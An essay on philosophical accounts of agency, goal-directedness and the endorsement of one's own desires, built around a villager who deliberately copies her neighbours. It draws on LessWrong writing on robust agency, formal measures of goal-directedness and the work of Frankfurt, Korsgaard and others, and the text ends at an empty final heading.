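# Coherent agency and the deliberate choice to imitate others

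## The question and where it comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in the broadest sense, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. This definition covers very different kinds of agents. Agency is coherent when a person's goals, preferences and plans do not conflict. Philosophers and decision theorists have studied what this coherence consists of. A more practical literature asks whether people should try to acquire it, and what they would miss if they simply did as others do.

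A woman moves to a village and, after thinking it over, decides to do whatever her neighbours do. She plants her beans the week they plant theirs, sends her children to the school they use, and buys the make of car they buy, without looking into their reasons. Nobody pressed her into this. She is busy, and the neighbours seem to manage well enough. She keeps to her decision, but in doing so she leaves nearly every particular choice to other people. What, if anything, does she lack that an agent ought to have?

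The case comes from a single sentence in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making. The discussion was about *Being a Robust Agent* (Raemon, 2018), an essay that urges readers to become more "robust" and "coherent" agents. Raemon is the pen name of Raymond Arnold, who has been an organiser of the forum since 2011, according to *The LessWrong Team*. He later revised the essay for the forum's review of its 2018 posts. He says the first version only hinted at an idea, and the revision tries to state it precisely.

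### The four elements of robust agency

Raemon writes that humans are by default "a kludgy bundle of impulses", meaning a clumsy patchwork that more or less works. But people can also reflect on how they decide, and so arrive at better policies, which are standing rules for what to do in many situations. Some readers will find becoming coherent attractive in itself. Raemon offers the rest robustness as a reason, by which he means the ability to succeed at new challenges in complicated settings. He lists four elements.

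The first is *deliberate agency*. A person stops merely going along with the behaviours she got from evolution and her social surroundings, and consciously chooses goals and ways of deciding that she endorses on reflection. In a comment on the first version, Raemon gave the example of Bob, who gets upset when people do a certain thing and keeps getting upset as they keep doing it. Raemon grants that getting upset can be a good policy, since anger sometimes changes what others do. But he objects that Bob never considered it as a policy, so it may not suit his circumstances.

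The second element is a *detailed understanding of oneself*. Raemon calls it "gears-level" understanding, forum slang for knowing how a thing's parts interact as well as what it usually does. It takes skills such as introspection and the ability to change how one decides. One of his examples is knowing the limits of one's own thinking. In this example, a person should know roughly how much calculation she can manage, not worry about carrying out a perfect strategy, and occasionally revisit an old strategy when she has new information or more time.

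*Coherence and consistency* come third. For example, someone who wants to lose weight and also wants to eat a lot of ice cream may be unable to do both. She can decide that losing weight matters less to her than she thought, or keep her favourite foods and cut back on calories overall. Similarly, someone who wants to make long-term plans but also wants to be free to drop them whenever she likes will annoy the people she planned with. The heading joins two properties that are better kept apart. Coherence in the strict sense is freedom from conflict among preferences, or among plans, held at one time. Stability over time means that preferences or plans persist, or change only in ways the person can foresee or endorse. Raemon values both because they make it easier to bargain with other people and with one's own future self. One reader who nominated the essay for the review described a small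 way he practised this. If he had planned a day of rest and found himself excited by work that morning, he would stop working anyway, so that he could learn to rely on his own agreements.

The last element is *game-theoretic soundness*. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Raemon points out that some of these others share one's interests, some are hostile, and many are confused, so a sound strategy has to work among all of them. His exotic example is Omega, the imaginary predictor in a well-known puzzle, who rewards people according to a forecast of what they will choose. His everyday example is being someone whose acquaintances can clearly see that they can trust her with sensitive information or power. In both cases the benefit comes from the policy others believe a person consistently follows, and a single good decision isn't enough to earn it. Raemon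 therefore also wants policies to be legible, so that other people can follow how someone decides, check it, and join her in more ambitious projects.

The forum's topic page, *Robust Agents* by Bloom and Arnold, defines robust agents more briefly as decision-makers who can perform well in a variety of situations because they have a coherent set of values and decision procedures. It contrasts them with humans who rely on folk wisdom or instinct and with AI systems built for a narrow set of goals. This definition combines an outcome with an explanation for it, but the outcome could occur without coherent values and procedures. For example, a villager who copied unusually capable neighbours might perform well in many situations without having worked out any values or procedures beyond the decision to copy.

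### When custom is the better guide

Raemon argues for robust agency in situations where he expects both instinct and common wisdom to fail, such as a changing environment. He does not claim that everyone should become a robust agent, and he distinguishes robust agency from instrumental rationality, which means doing what best serves one's goals. Following instinct or common wisdom may be the most rational course for someone whose goals are simple and well understood, whose social setting has clear rules, or who faces the kind of situation human evolution prepared her for.

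This concession matters because it means that the woman in the village might be choosing well by her own goals. When another commenter asked whether the essay recommended robust agency even to people it would not help, Raemon replied that it may be instrumentally rational for some people in some situations and unhelpful for others. In another comment he went further and guessed that most people of average intelligence would do best to let somebody else work out the theory of good decisions and simplify it into something easy to learn. This amounts to recommending that they adopt the results of other people's thinking. He also warns that people who rebuild their decision-making from the ground up can end up worse off in the short term, and he advises readers to secure money, work and friends first.

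### The deliberate copier

While preparing the revision, Raemon wondered in a comment whether "robust agency" was the right name. He wrote that the core idea was deciding on purpose what sort of agent to be, and that "deliberate agency" might describe it better. He thought robustness mattered only because the environment was going to change and other agents were around. He suggested that robust agency might be one cluster of strategies within deliberate agency. A commenter, Pattern, asked where the two might not overlap. Raemon answered that all robust agency is deliberate agency, but not the reverse, because someone might deliberately decide to always "just copy what your neighbors are doing and not think too hard about ...".

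This can look inconsistent with the essay, which lists deliberate agency as one element of robust agency, so that deliberate agency seems to be both a part of robust agency and the larger category around it. There is no contradiction. The essay lists conditions that a person must meet, while the comment concerns the class of people who meet them, and each further condition makes the class smaller. Having three sides is one element of being an equilateral triangle, and equilateral triangles are, for that reason, a subset of three-sided figures. Let D be the people who have deliberate agency, U those who understand themselves in detail, C those who are coherent and G those who are game-theoretically sound. Robust agents are then the people in all four groups:

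R = D ∩ U ∩ C ∩ G, and therefore R ⊆ D.

The deliberate copier belongs to D and falls outside R.

The formula is more precise than Raemon's own view. In the same reply he repeated that his list was illustrative, not a set of precise criteria, so the copier's exclusion rests on his judgement of the case and not on a definition. He also did not say which condition the copier fails. The phrase about not thinking too hard suggests that it is self-understanding. It is less obvious that she must be incoherent, or that her neighbours would find her hard to trust.

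The reply is in tension with the essay. Under the first element, Raemon tells readers not to go along with whatever their social environment has put together, yet the copier goes along with hers in nearly everything. She counts as a deliberate agent only because she decided to do so, perhaps years ago, and Raemon does not discuss whether that one decision is enough.

A July 2019 sequel to *Being a Robust Agent* extends the idea to organisations. In it, Raemon advises assuming that an organisation is not an agent unless somebody has taken care to make it one. Its members may all agree, individually and in a meeting, that a decision would be good, and the organisation may still fail to act on it.

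### Agents, goals, preferences, utilities and policies

Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, treats "agency" as a term of art and declines to define it before starting the inquiry. The word is easiest to use in a modest sense, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour is goal-directed. Stronger senses get their own adjectives, such as "deliberate", "robust" or "autonomous". Behaviour is goal-directed if it occurs because it tends to bring about a certain result, the *goal*, and would change if it stopped doing so. For example, a dog chasing a ball swerves when the ball bounces sideways, tries to get round a fence, and stops running once it has the ball.

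To *prefer* A to B is to consider A more desirable or more worthy of choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains. A preference therefore requires at least two items to compare, while a goal does not. A preference also belongs to someone, and the same encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes "she prefers X to Y" from the claim that X is objectively better than Y.

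*Utility* is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists weight each utility by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected utility of an option:

EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s)

Here s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of each state, and u(A, s) is the utility of choosing A in that state. Suppose a gardener thinks a late frost has a probability of 0.3. Planting early has a utility of 10 without frost and 0 with it, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Planting late has a utility of 6 either way, so she should plant early. If the probability of frost rose to 0.5, the expected utility of planting early would fall to 5, and she should plant late.

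People do not have to do this calculation to be rational. A reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, presents the theory as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures. On this account, rational people act as if they maximised expected utility, but they may not even have the concept. The theory therefore does not automatically rule out copying. For example, a gardener who plants early because the neighbours do has made the choice that the calculation favours.

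"Do what the neighbours do" is an unusual *policy*. This short rule covers decisions about beans, schools and cars, but a person can't follow it until other people have acted.

### Four questions in one

People who ask whether the copier is a genuine agent may be asking any of four things, and the word "genuine" does not help to separate them, because philosophers use it for both a low threshold and a high one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, "genuine agency" can belong to beings that are incapable of intentional action, and one account it covers attributes a minimal agency to bacteria. The same survey reports the complaint that the usual theory of action, which explains actions by the desires, beliefs and intentions that cause them, fails to explain "genuine self-governance". The philosopher Alfred Mele replies that whether an agent takes part in an action is a separate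 question from whether the action shows human agency at its best.

*Is she goal-directed?* This depends on what explains her behaviour and what would change it. Her neighbours plant in a certain week to get beans, and she may or may not share that goal. Copying them may also have its own goal, such as saving effort or fitting in, and one can then ask whether she would stop if it no longer served that goal. The fact that she takes so little initiative does not settle the question, since Ferrero observes that an agent can sometimes coast or drift, provided that she monitors events and is ready to step in.

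*Is she deliberate?* That depends on her history and her attitudes. A second villager might copy the same neighbours from habit, without ever having thought about it, and on an ordinary day nobody could tell the two women apart. Raemon's first element includes goals as well as ways of deciding. The first villager has certainly chosen a way of deciding, but the one-sentence example doesn't specify whether she has also chosen her goals or takes those from the neighbours too.

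Whether she is robust depends as much on the village as on her. Robust agency is deliberate agency that keeps working in new circumstances and among other agents, so we would need to know how well her neighbours choose, and what happens to her when they move away or meet something none of them has seen before.

*Is she autonomous?* Autonomy means governing one's own life, which takes more than being an agent. For Ferrero, questions about autonomy arise only for "full-blooded" agents, his term for beings who, like adult humans, can plan far ahead, give reasons for what they do and reflect critically on their ends. He leaves open how to describe people who act under another's spell or authority, whose agency seems severely constrained but not bypassed. The copier differs from these people because her neighbours give no orders and may not know she is copying them. Autonomy also doesn't guarantee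 robustness. A man who chose to build his whole life around a single trade may govern it as fully as anyone does and still be lost when the trade disappears.

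## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Goal-directed behaviour is a modest standard for agency, but it is hard to apply. An observer sees only what a system did and has to work out what it would have done if its behaviour had stopped producing the result. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that it still has no standard definition. Some accounts set a lower standard than goal-directedness. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a minimal dimension of agency that requires only a disposition to start one of a fixed set of responses to outside stimuli. A motion-sensitive light switch has that disposition, though the paper adds that we do not credit it with much agency.

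Three borderline cases help compare the definitions. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. The digger wasp *Sphex* stocks her nest with crickets by what looks like an unvarying routine. An imaginary bird copies the ring of a telephone it hears through a window. The ring is meant to fetch someone, but the bird may make the same sound for another purpose or for none.

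### The wasp and her cricket

Before she lays her eggs, the wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. In the famous version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. On one occasion, the experimenter moved the cricket forty times in a row, and she did the same thing each time. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter then made it widely known, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

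Keijzer (2013) traced the story back in *The Sphex story* and found that the evidence for it is much weaker than its retellings suggest. Wooldridge seems to have taken it from a popular biology book of 1931. The same paragraph of that book describes an American wasp that dragged her prey straight in after it had been moved a few times, but Wooldridge left this out. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket in directly after two or three trials. He treated these wasps as the exception.

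Later observers got results in between. George and Elizabeth Peckham, the entomologists who studied the American wasp, saw her go in alone four times on one day, four on the next and seven on the last before she dragged the prey in. Baerends counted up to twenty repetitions in a related species that hunts caterpillars. Teschner found no more than three or four in another species, and pointed out that some wasps go inside to turn round, so the visit serves a purpose. In the largest trial that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann put the prey in fifteen unusual positions for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

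Keijzer concludes that the evidence was equivocal from the start, and that no behavioural scientist who has worked on the matter in the last hundred years would call wasp behaviour completely fixed or completely variable. The retold story is also a weaker example of behaviour without a goal than it looks. Even the wasp that repeats herself forty times has to find the cricket wherever the experimenter put it and bring it back to the same place. Her behaviour therefore varies as needed to return the cricket to the threshold, though she fails to adjust it to get the cricket into the burrow.

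### Beliefs and desires as causes

On the usual theory of action, a man walks to the well because he wants water and believes the well has some. This account fits people best. It excludes thermostats unless we call the bend of a metal strip a belief about the temperature, which would leave little of the ordinary meaning of "belief".

The wasp and the bird are harder cases because the theory refers to states inside the animal that nobody can read off from its movements. Some philosophers relied on the Sphex story to draw conclusions about these states. Peter Carruthers, for example, took it to show that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal of her routine. But if many wasps break out of the loop, the story can't support that conclusion about wasps in general. Successful behaviour doesn't prove that an animal has such a conception either. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and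 Anthony Dickinson, whom Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) cite in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that approaching food is not in itself intentional, and that only strict laboratory conditions can test whether an animal acts intentionally. The imaginary bird might want to bring someone to the window, but we couldn't tell from its song alone.

### The intentional stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's alternative, on which we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. We do not have to find the mental states first. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. It is one of several levels of explanation, and is most useful when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or its design.

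The intentional stance adds little for the thermostat. Saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour correctly, but so does knowing only that it closes a switch below 20 degrees. For the wasp, the stance predicts correctly on ordinary days but fails on some days when an experimenter interferes. Whether the stance suits the bird depends on when it rings. If it rings mainly when people are near, assuming that it wants attention predicts more than a list of the sounds it has heard would.

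A system can also fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what an expert at stopping water would do in its place. The paper uses this example to criticise an earlier formal version of Dennett's idea, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by reference to an objective. That version depends only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent.

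### The causal adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm sets a price to make a profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues present their proposal as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

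They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start to choose left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

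A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that, under stated assumptions, identifies the decisions and goals from the results.

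The thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

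The cricket test is close to an experiment of this kind, since it changes what happens when a wasp goes in alone. The ten wasps that broke the loop in Brockmann's trial adapted to the change. Twelve repeated the visit every time and had still not adapted by the fifteenth, so the definition seems to fit some wasps of the species and not others. One could treat the looping wasps like the thermostat and include the evolution of the routine, which would probably have gone differently if prey never got stuck.

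Suppose that the bird's ringing brings someone with seed. An experimenter could test whether the bird rings to get food by making the same sound bring a cat instead. If the bird stopped, that would show it had been ringing for what the sound brought. If it carried on, food would not be its goal. It might still have another goal, such as attracting a mate, but that would need a separate experiment. The same test applies to a person who copies her neighbours.

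One weakness of the test is that its result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves out the mouse's real goal but includes something that leads directly to it, the algorithm labels that thing as the goal instead. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone must mark in advance which variables are "mechanisms", the settings that govern how other variables behave, and that the 2022 paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can be classified as an agent or not, depending on how the investigator draws the model. The test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas Dennett's view suggests that agency is a matter of degree.

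### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of the scientists behind the causal test, replace the yes or no with a number. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It expresses how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max_{m ∈ M_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

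The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the system's actual policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each option in each situation.
- U is the candidate goal, written as a utility function.
- D is a decision, Pa_D is the information on which the decision depends, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.
- M_U is a set of model policies. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, it contains the most random policy that reaches exactly that level.
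- log m(D | Pa_D) is the accuracy with which a model m predicts the option taken. It is 0 if the model was certain of that option, and more negative the less likely the model made it.
- E_π is the average over the situations and choices that the actual policy produces, and max selects the model that predicts best.

Each model is as random as possible for a given level of performance on U, which avoids any further assumptions about the system. The models cover every level of competence because a clumsy agent may still be pursuing a goal.

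For a small example, put the mouse on a floor without ice, where it can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. With one decision and two options, the models all have the form

m(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β represents how reliably the model pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to go towards the cheese. The best predictor of this mouse has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average accuracy, using natural logarithms, is

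0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess between two options has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose by coin toss would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not change when the utilities are rescaled, and that it is always zero for a goal the system cannot affect. They also tested the measure on simulated policies in a small grid with a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 (with four squares it was 18.9). Success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at anything when many policies would succeed.

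A working thermostat gets the full score on this measure, 0.69 per decision, because it has two options, on and off, and always takes the one that brings the room closer to 20 degrees. It would keep that score if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, even though it would then make the wrong choice every time. The formula gives a system that reliably defeats a goal the same score as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, which would give the rewired thermostat a score of −0.69.

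The calculation is also limited because it averages over choices and ignores their order. On the Peckhams' first day, the wasp went in alone four times and took the effective option, pulling the prey in, on the fifth. Treating her behaviour as a fixed policy gives 0.19, or −0.19 with the sign, but the order of her choices is the best evidence that she had learned something.

The bird's score depends on which variables we measure it against. If we use its own sounds, any bird that responds to each situation in a fixed way gets the highest possible score, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly the sounds it makes. MacDermott and colleagues give the same warning about scoring a language model on the text it produces. If we use food that the bird's ringing does not affect, the bird scores zero. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of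 variables provides, and that finding no such evidence does not show that a system has no goals.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They think Dennett's followers should accept this, because on his view different ascriptions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

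Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern cases where nothing the system does makes a difference. In a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so they say every mouse there counts as perfectly goal-directed. They make a similar point about a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These examples do little to undermine the measure. When all policies earn the same utility, the only model in the set is the random one, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the grid without cheese, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to read the zero as an absence of evidence. Their objection is stronger when they say that the modeller decides whether the mouse's options have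 equal utility, because the options differ in utility if it matters to the mouse how soon it reaches the black hole.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or the cheese now rather than tomorrow. These descriptions set different conditions on the goal, but the same run across the grid may fit all of them.

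Adding a second mouse to the grid makes each mouse's best move depend on the other's. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. The simple causal models behind MEG do not allow this mutual dependence. Methods from game theory can handle it, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for measuring goal-directedness among people in a village, where everybody reacts to everybody else.

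Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program, a probe, to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They infer that systems can embody the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it, though they allow that theirs may have been the wrong kind of learner. The experiment tested only one method, on very simple networks.

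The best reply is to accept that the measure is relative and to ask what it is relative to. Once an investigator has stated the candidate goal, the options and the environment, the score is fixed, and anyone else can check it. She can also compare candidates. Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and consider two mice with two candidate goals:

| Behaviour | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "end up on the right" |
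|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese to either side | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

If the cheese were always on the right, the mice would behave identically and each would score 0.69 for both goals. Their goals are ambiguous in that environment, but moving the cheese removes the ambiguity. Finer distinctions, such as whether a mouse pursues this cheese or any cheese, require further experiments of the same kind. If no possible experiment would separate two descriptions, they predict the same behaviour, and someone who only wants to predict the mouse does not need to choose between them.

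Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that such measures are useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, so there is fairly little disagreement about practice. Their argument does succeed against anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed a thing is without specifying a goal. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the second mouse, which involves computation as well as definition.

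### What the minimal definition leaves out

None of these tests concerns where a goal came from. Somebody set the thermostat to 20 degrees, and it would score just as well if set to 15. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI systems, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination. Humans and other natural agents, they add, also form and revise their ultimate goals. A person could pass every test above while pursuing a goal she adopted from someone else and never considered.

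The tests also assess goals one at a time or add them into a single utility function, so a high score does not show that a system's goals are compatible. If a house's heating is set to 22 degrees and its air conditioning to 18, each device may respond correctly to every reading, but the two will work against each other all day. Lassiter and Bent therefore list goal-directed behaviour separately from temporal coherence, meaning keeping memory, context and intent logically consistent.

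## Deliberate agency: deciding how to decide

A deliberate agent pursues her goals competently and has also chosen or endorsed both those goals and her ways of deciding. Someone may choose her methods carefully without ever questioning her goals. Philosophers of action have mostly studied the goals, asking how a person makes a desire her own. Work on second-order decisions, which are decisions about how to make or avoid later decisions, deals with the methods.

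### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act her *will*. A person who wants a particular desire to be her will has a *second-order volition*.

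Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he might even make sure he can't.

An agent with no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. He acts on his desires but does not care which of them moves him. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults. He compares two addicts with the same physical addiction, both of whom always give in to it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he loses a struggle when he gives in. The other is a wanton, who may also feel some desire to abstain but does not care which desire he acts on, so giving in is not a defeat for him.

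A third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this addict's will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes it of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own. By the same reasoning, a man who has copied his neighbours since childhood, and could hardly stop, might make the habit his own by endorsing it.

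Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason well and deliberate about how to get what he wants. Suppose a man wants above all to fit in, works out that copying his neighbours is the most efficient way to do it, and adopts that as his policy. He has decided how to decide, but he is still a wanton if he has never cared whether the wish to fit in should govern him.

In a footnote, Frankfurt describes a more extreme copier, A, who admires B so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves B, without knowing what it is. The case is awkward for Frankfurt because he holds that someone who wants a certain desire to be her will must already have that desire. He leaves the problem unresolved. A is not a wanton, since he cares what his will is, but he has left its content to B. The woman in the village goes less far, because she copies what her neighbours do and may have her own purposes in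 doing it.

### Who endorses the endorser?

If a desire becomes a person's own because she endorses it, one can ask whether the endorsement is also her own. Suppose she wants to work, and she endorses that desire by wanting it to move her. If every desire must be endorsed by another that is itself her own, she needs a third desire to endorse the second, a fourth to endorse the third, and so on without end. If the series stops at the second desire, Frankfurt has to explain why that desire has an authority that the first lacked.

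In *Free Agency*, Watson raises the objection by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. These are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem, and replies that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work has decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that she refuses to go on asking. He adds that if the commitment is what settles the conflict, the levels of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

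Watson distinguishes what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she sees no reason to stay married. Watson attributes this aversion to acculturation. She may feel guilty if she acts against it, but it is no more one of her values than an appetite is.

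This is a useful way to question a habit of following custom, but it does not fully resolve the regress. Watson argues that a person can't reject all her values at once, because she needs some of them to criticise the others. That explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere, but not why it should stop at the values she happens to have, which may also have come from her neighbours.

Charles Taylor, in *Responsibility for Self*, distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. A person evaluates weakly when she arranges her desires for convenience, for example by putting off lunch so that she can both swim and eat. She evaluates strongly when she judges some desires to be nobler or more worthwhile than others. The woman who copies because she is busy has evaluated her options weakly, but may not have evaluated them strongly.

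Frankfurt kept revising his reply. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the revisions through decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction. Satisfaction in this sense requires no further endorsement, only the absence of any inclination to change one's condition. Peeters accepts that the revisions stop the regress, but thinks identification is too strong a test of being a person and satisfaction too weak. Satisfaction might be too weak because someone who has never thought about how she lives may also have no inclination to change it. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, object to wholeheartedness as an ideal because they think ambivalence can add to a person's well-being.

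### Korsgaard's answer

Frankfurt ends the regress with a commitment. Korsgaard, in her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, looks for an answer in what reflection requires. A person who notices a desire can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and it does if she can endorse it on reflection. Korsgaard sees that this also threatens a regress, because the person needs some ground for endorsing the desire.

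Korsgaard takes her answer from Kant. A will that chooses for reasons must act on some principle. A free will can't take its principle from outside, and its own desires count as outside until it has endorsed them. So it must give itself a principle, which at this stage need only have the form of a law. Korsgaard illustrates this form with an example from Plato. Keeping my weapon because I want it for myself is a good principle of action, and so is refusing to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Refusing to return your weapon because I want it for myself is a bad one. The bad principle has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the second, so the fault must lie in how it combines them.

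The content of the law comes from what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone may think of herself as a friend, a citizen or a member of a religion, and each of these gives her reasons and obligations. The copier might take her village's customs as her law because she values herself as a member of the village.

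Korsgaard also disagrees with Frankfurt that an adult human can be a wanton. She thinks that someone who always follows the desire of the moment must be treating that desire as a reason. Doing so commits the person to a principle, and Korsgaard counts this commitment as a second-order volition. If she is right, a villager who copies from habit must be treating her neighbours' example as a reason, so she differs less from the deliberate copier. But the argument is more convincing for people who are reflecting than for those who aren't. Korsgaard herself says that the mind needs a reason before it can go forward "at least as long as it reflects".

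Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it might simply watch the beliefs and actions of the unreflective self. Korsgaard's reply to the regress also leaves open which practical identity a person should have. She acknowledges this and offers a further argument for moral obligations. Without that argument, a person can be a law to herself and still adopt the law of an egoist, or of whatever group she belongs to.

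### Strategies for deciding less

The account closest to the copier's situation is *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit study the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. Their 1998 working paper sorts these strategies by how much thought they require beforehand and at the moment of decision. Part of the burden may fall on someone other than the person who adopts the strategy.

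| Strategy | Cost before | Cost at the moment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | High | Low | A former smoker never has a cigarette, even late at night |
| Presumption | High | Low | A man stays away from weddings and funerals unless they involve close family |
| Routine | High | Low | A commuter takes the same road every day |
| Standard | Varies | Low to medium | A driver resolves to go slowly on snowy days |
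| Small steps | Low | Low | A woman lives with her partner before deciding whether to marry him |
| Picking | Low | Low | A shopper takes any toothpaste off the shelf |
| Heuristic | Low | Low | A voter in a local election goes by party |
| Delegation | Low | High, for someone else | A person lets a wise friend decide |

These burdens are typical, but there are exceptions. For example, a rule about where to put the forks takes little thought, because any arrangement will do as long as everyone keeps to it. The paper does not recommend the remaining combination, in which the burden is heavy both before and at the moment of decision, as it is for Hamlet.

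A rule settles nearly everything in advance, so it gives bad results in cases its maker did not foresee. A presumption allows for such cases. It also lets a person who lacks information act until she learns of a reason to stop, whereas a rule with exceptions requires her to know first whether an exception applies. A standard leaves more to be decided at the time. If it tells drivers to go slowly, for example, each driver still has to judge what counts as slow.

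People who take small steps can still turn back, and they can also be seen as leaving part of the decision to their future selves. Picking means choosing without a reason, such as by tossing a coin. People do this when little is at stake, but also when the choice is so big or the options so different that they don't know how to compare them.

Delegation works best when the delegate is trustworthy and either knows more than the person delegating or has less trouble with temptation. It can also be unfair. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give the example of a parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem entirely to the other parent. The other parent may choose well, but should not have to carry that responsibility alone.

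### Where copying fits

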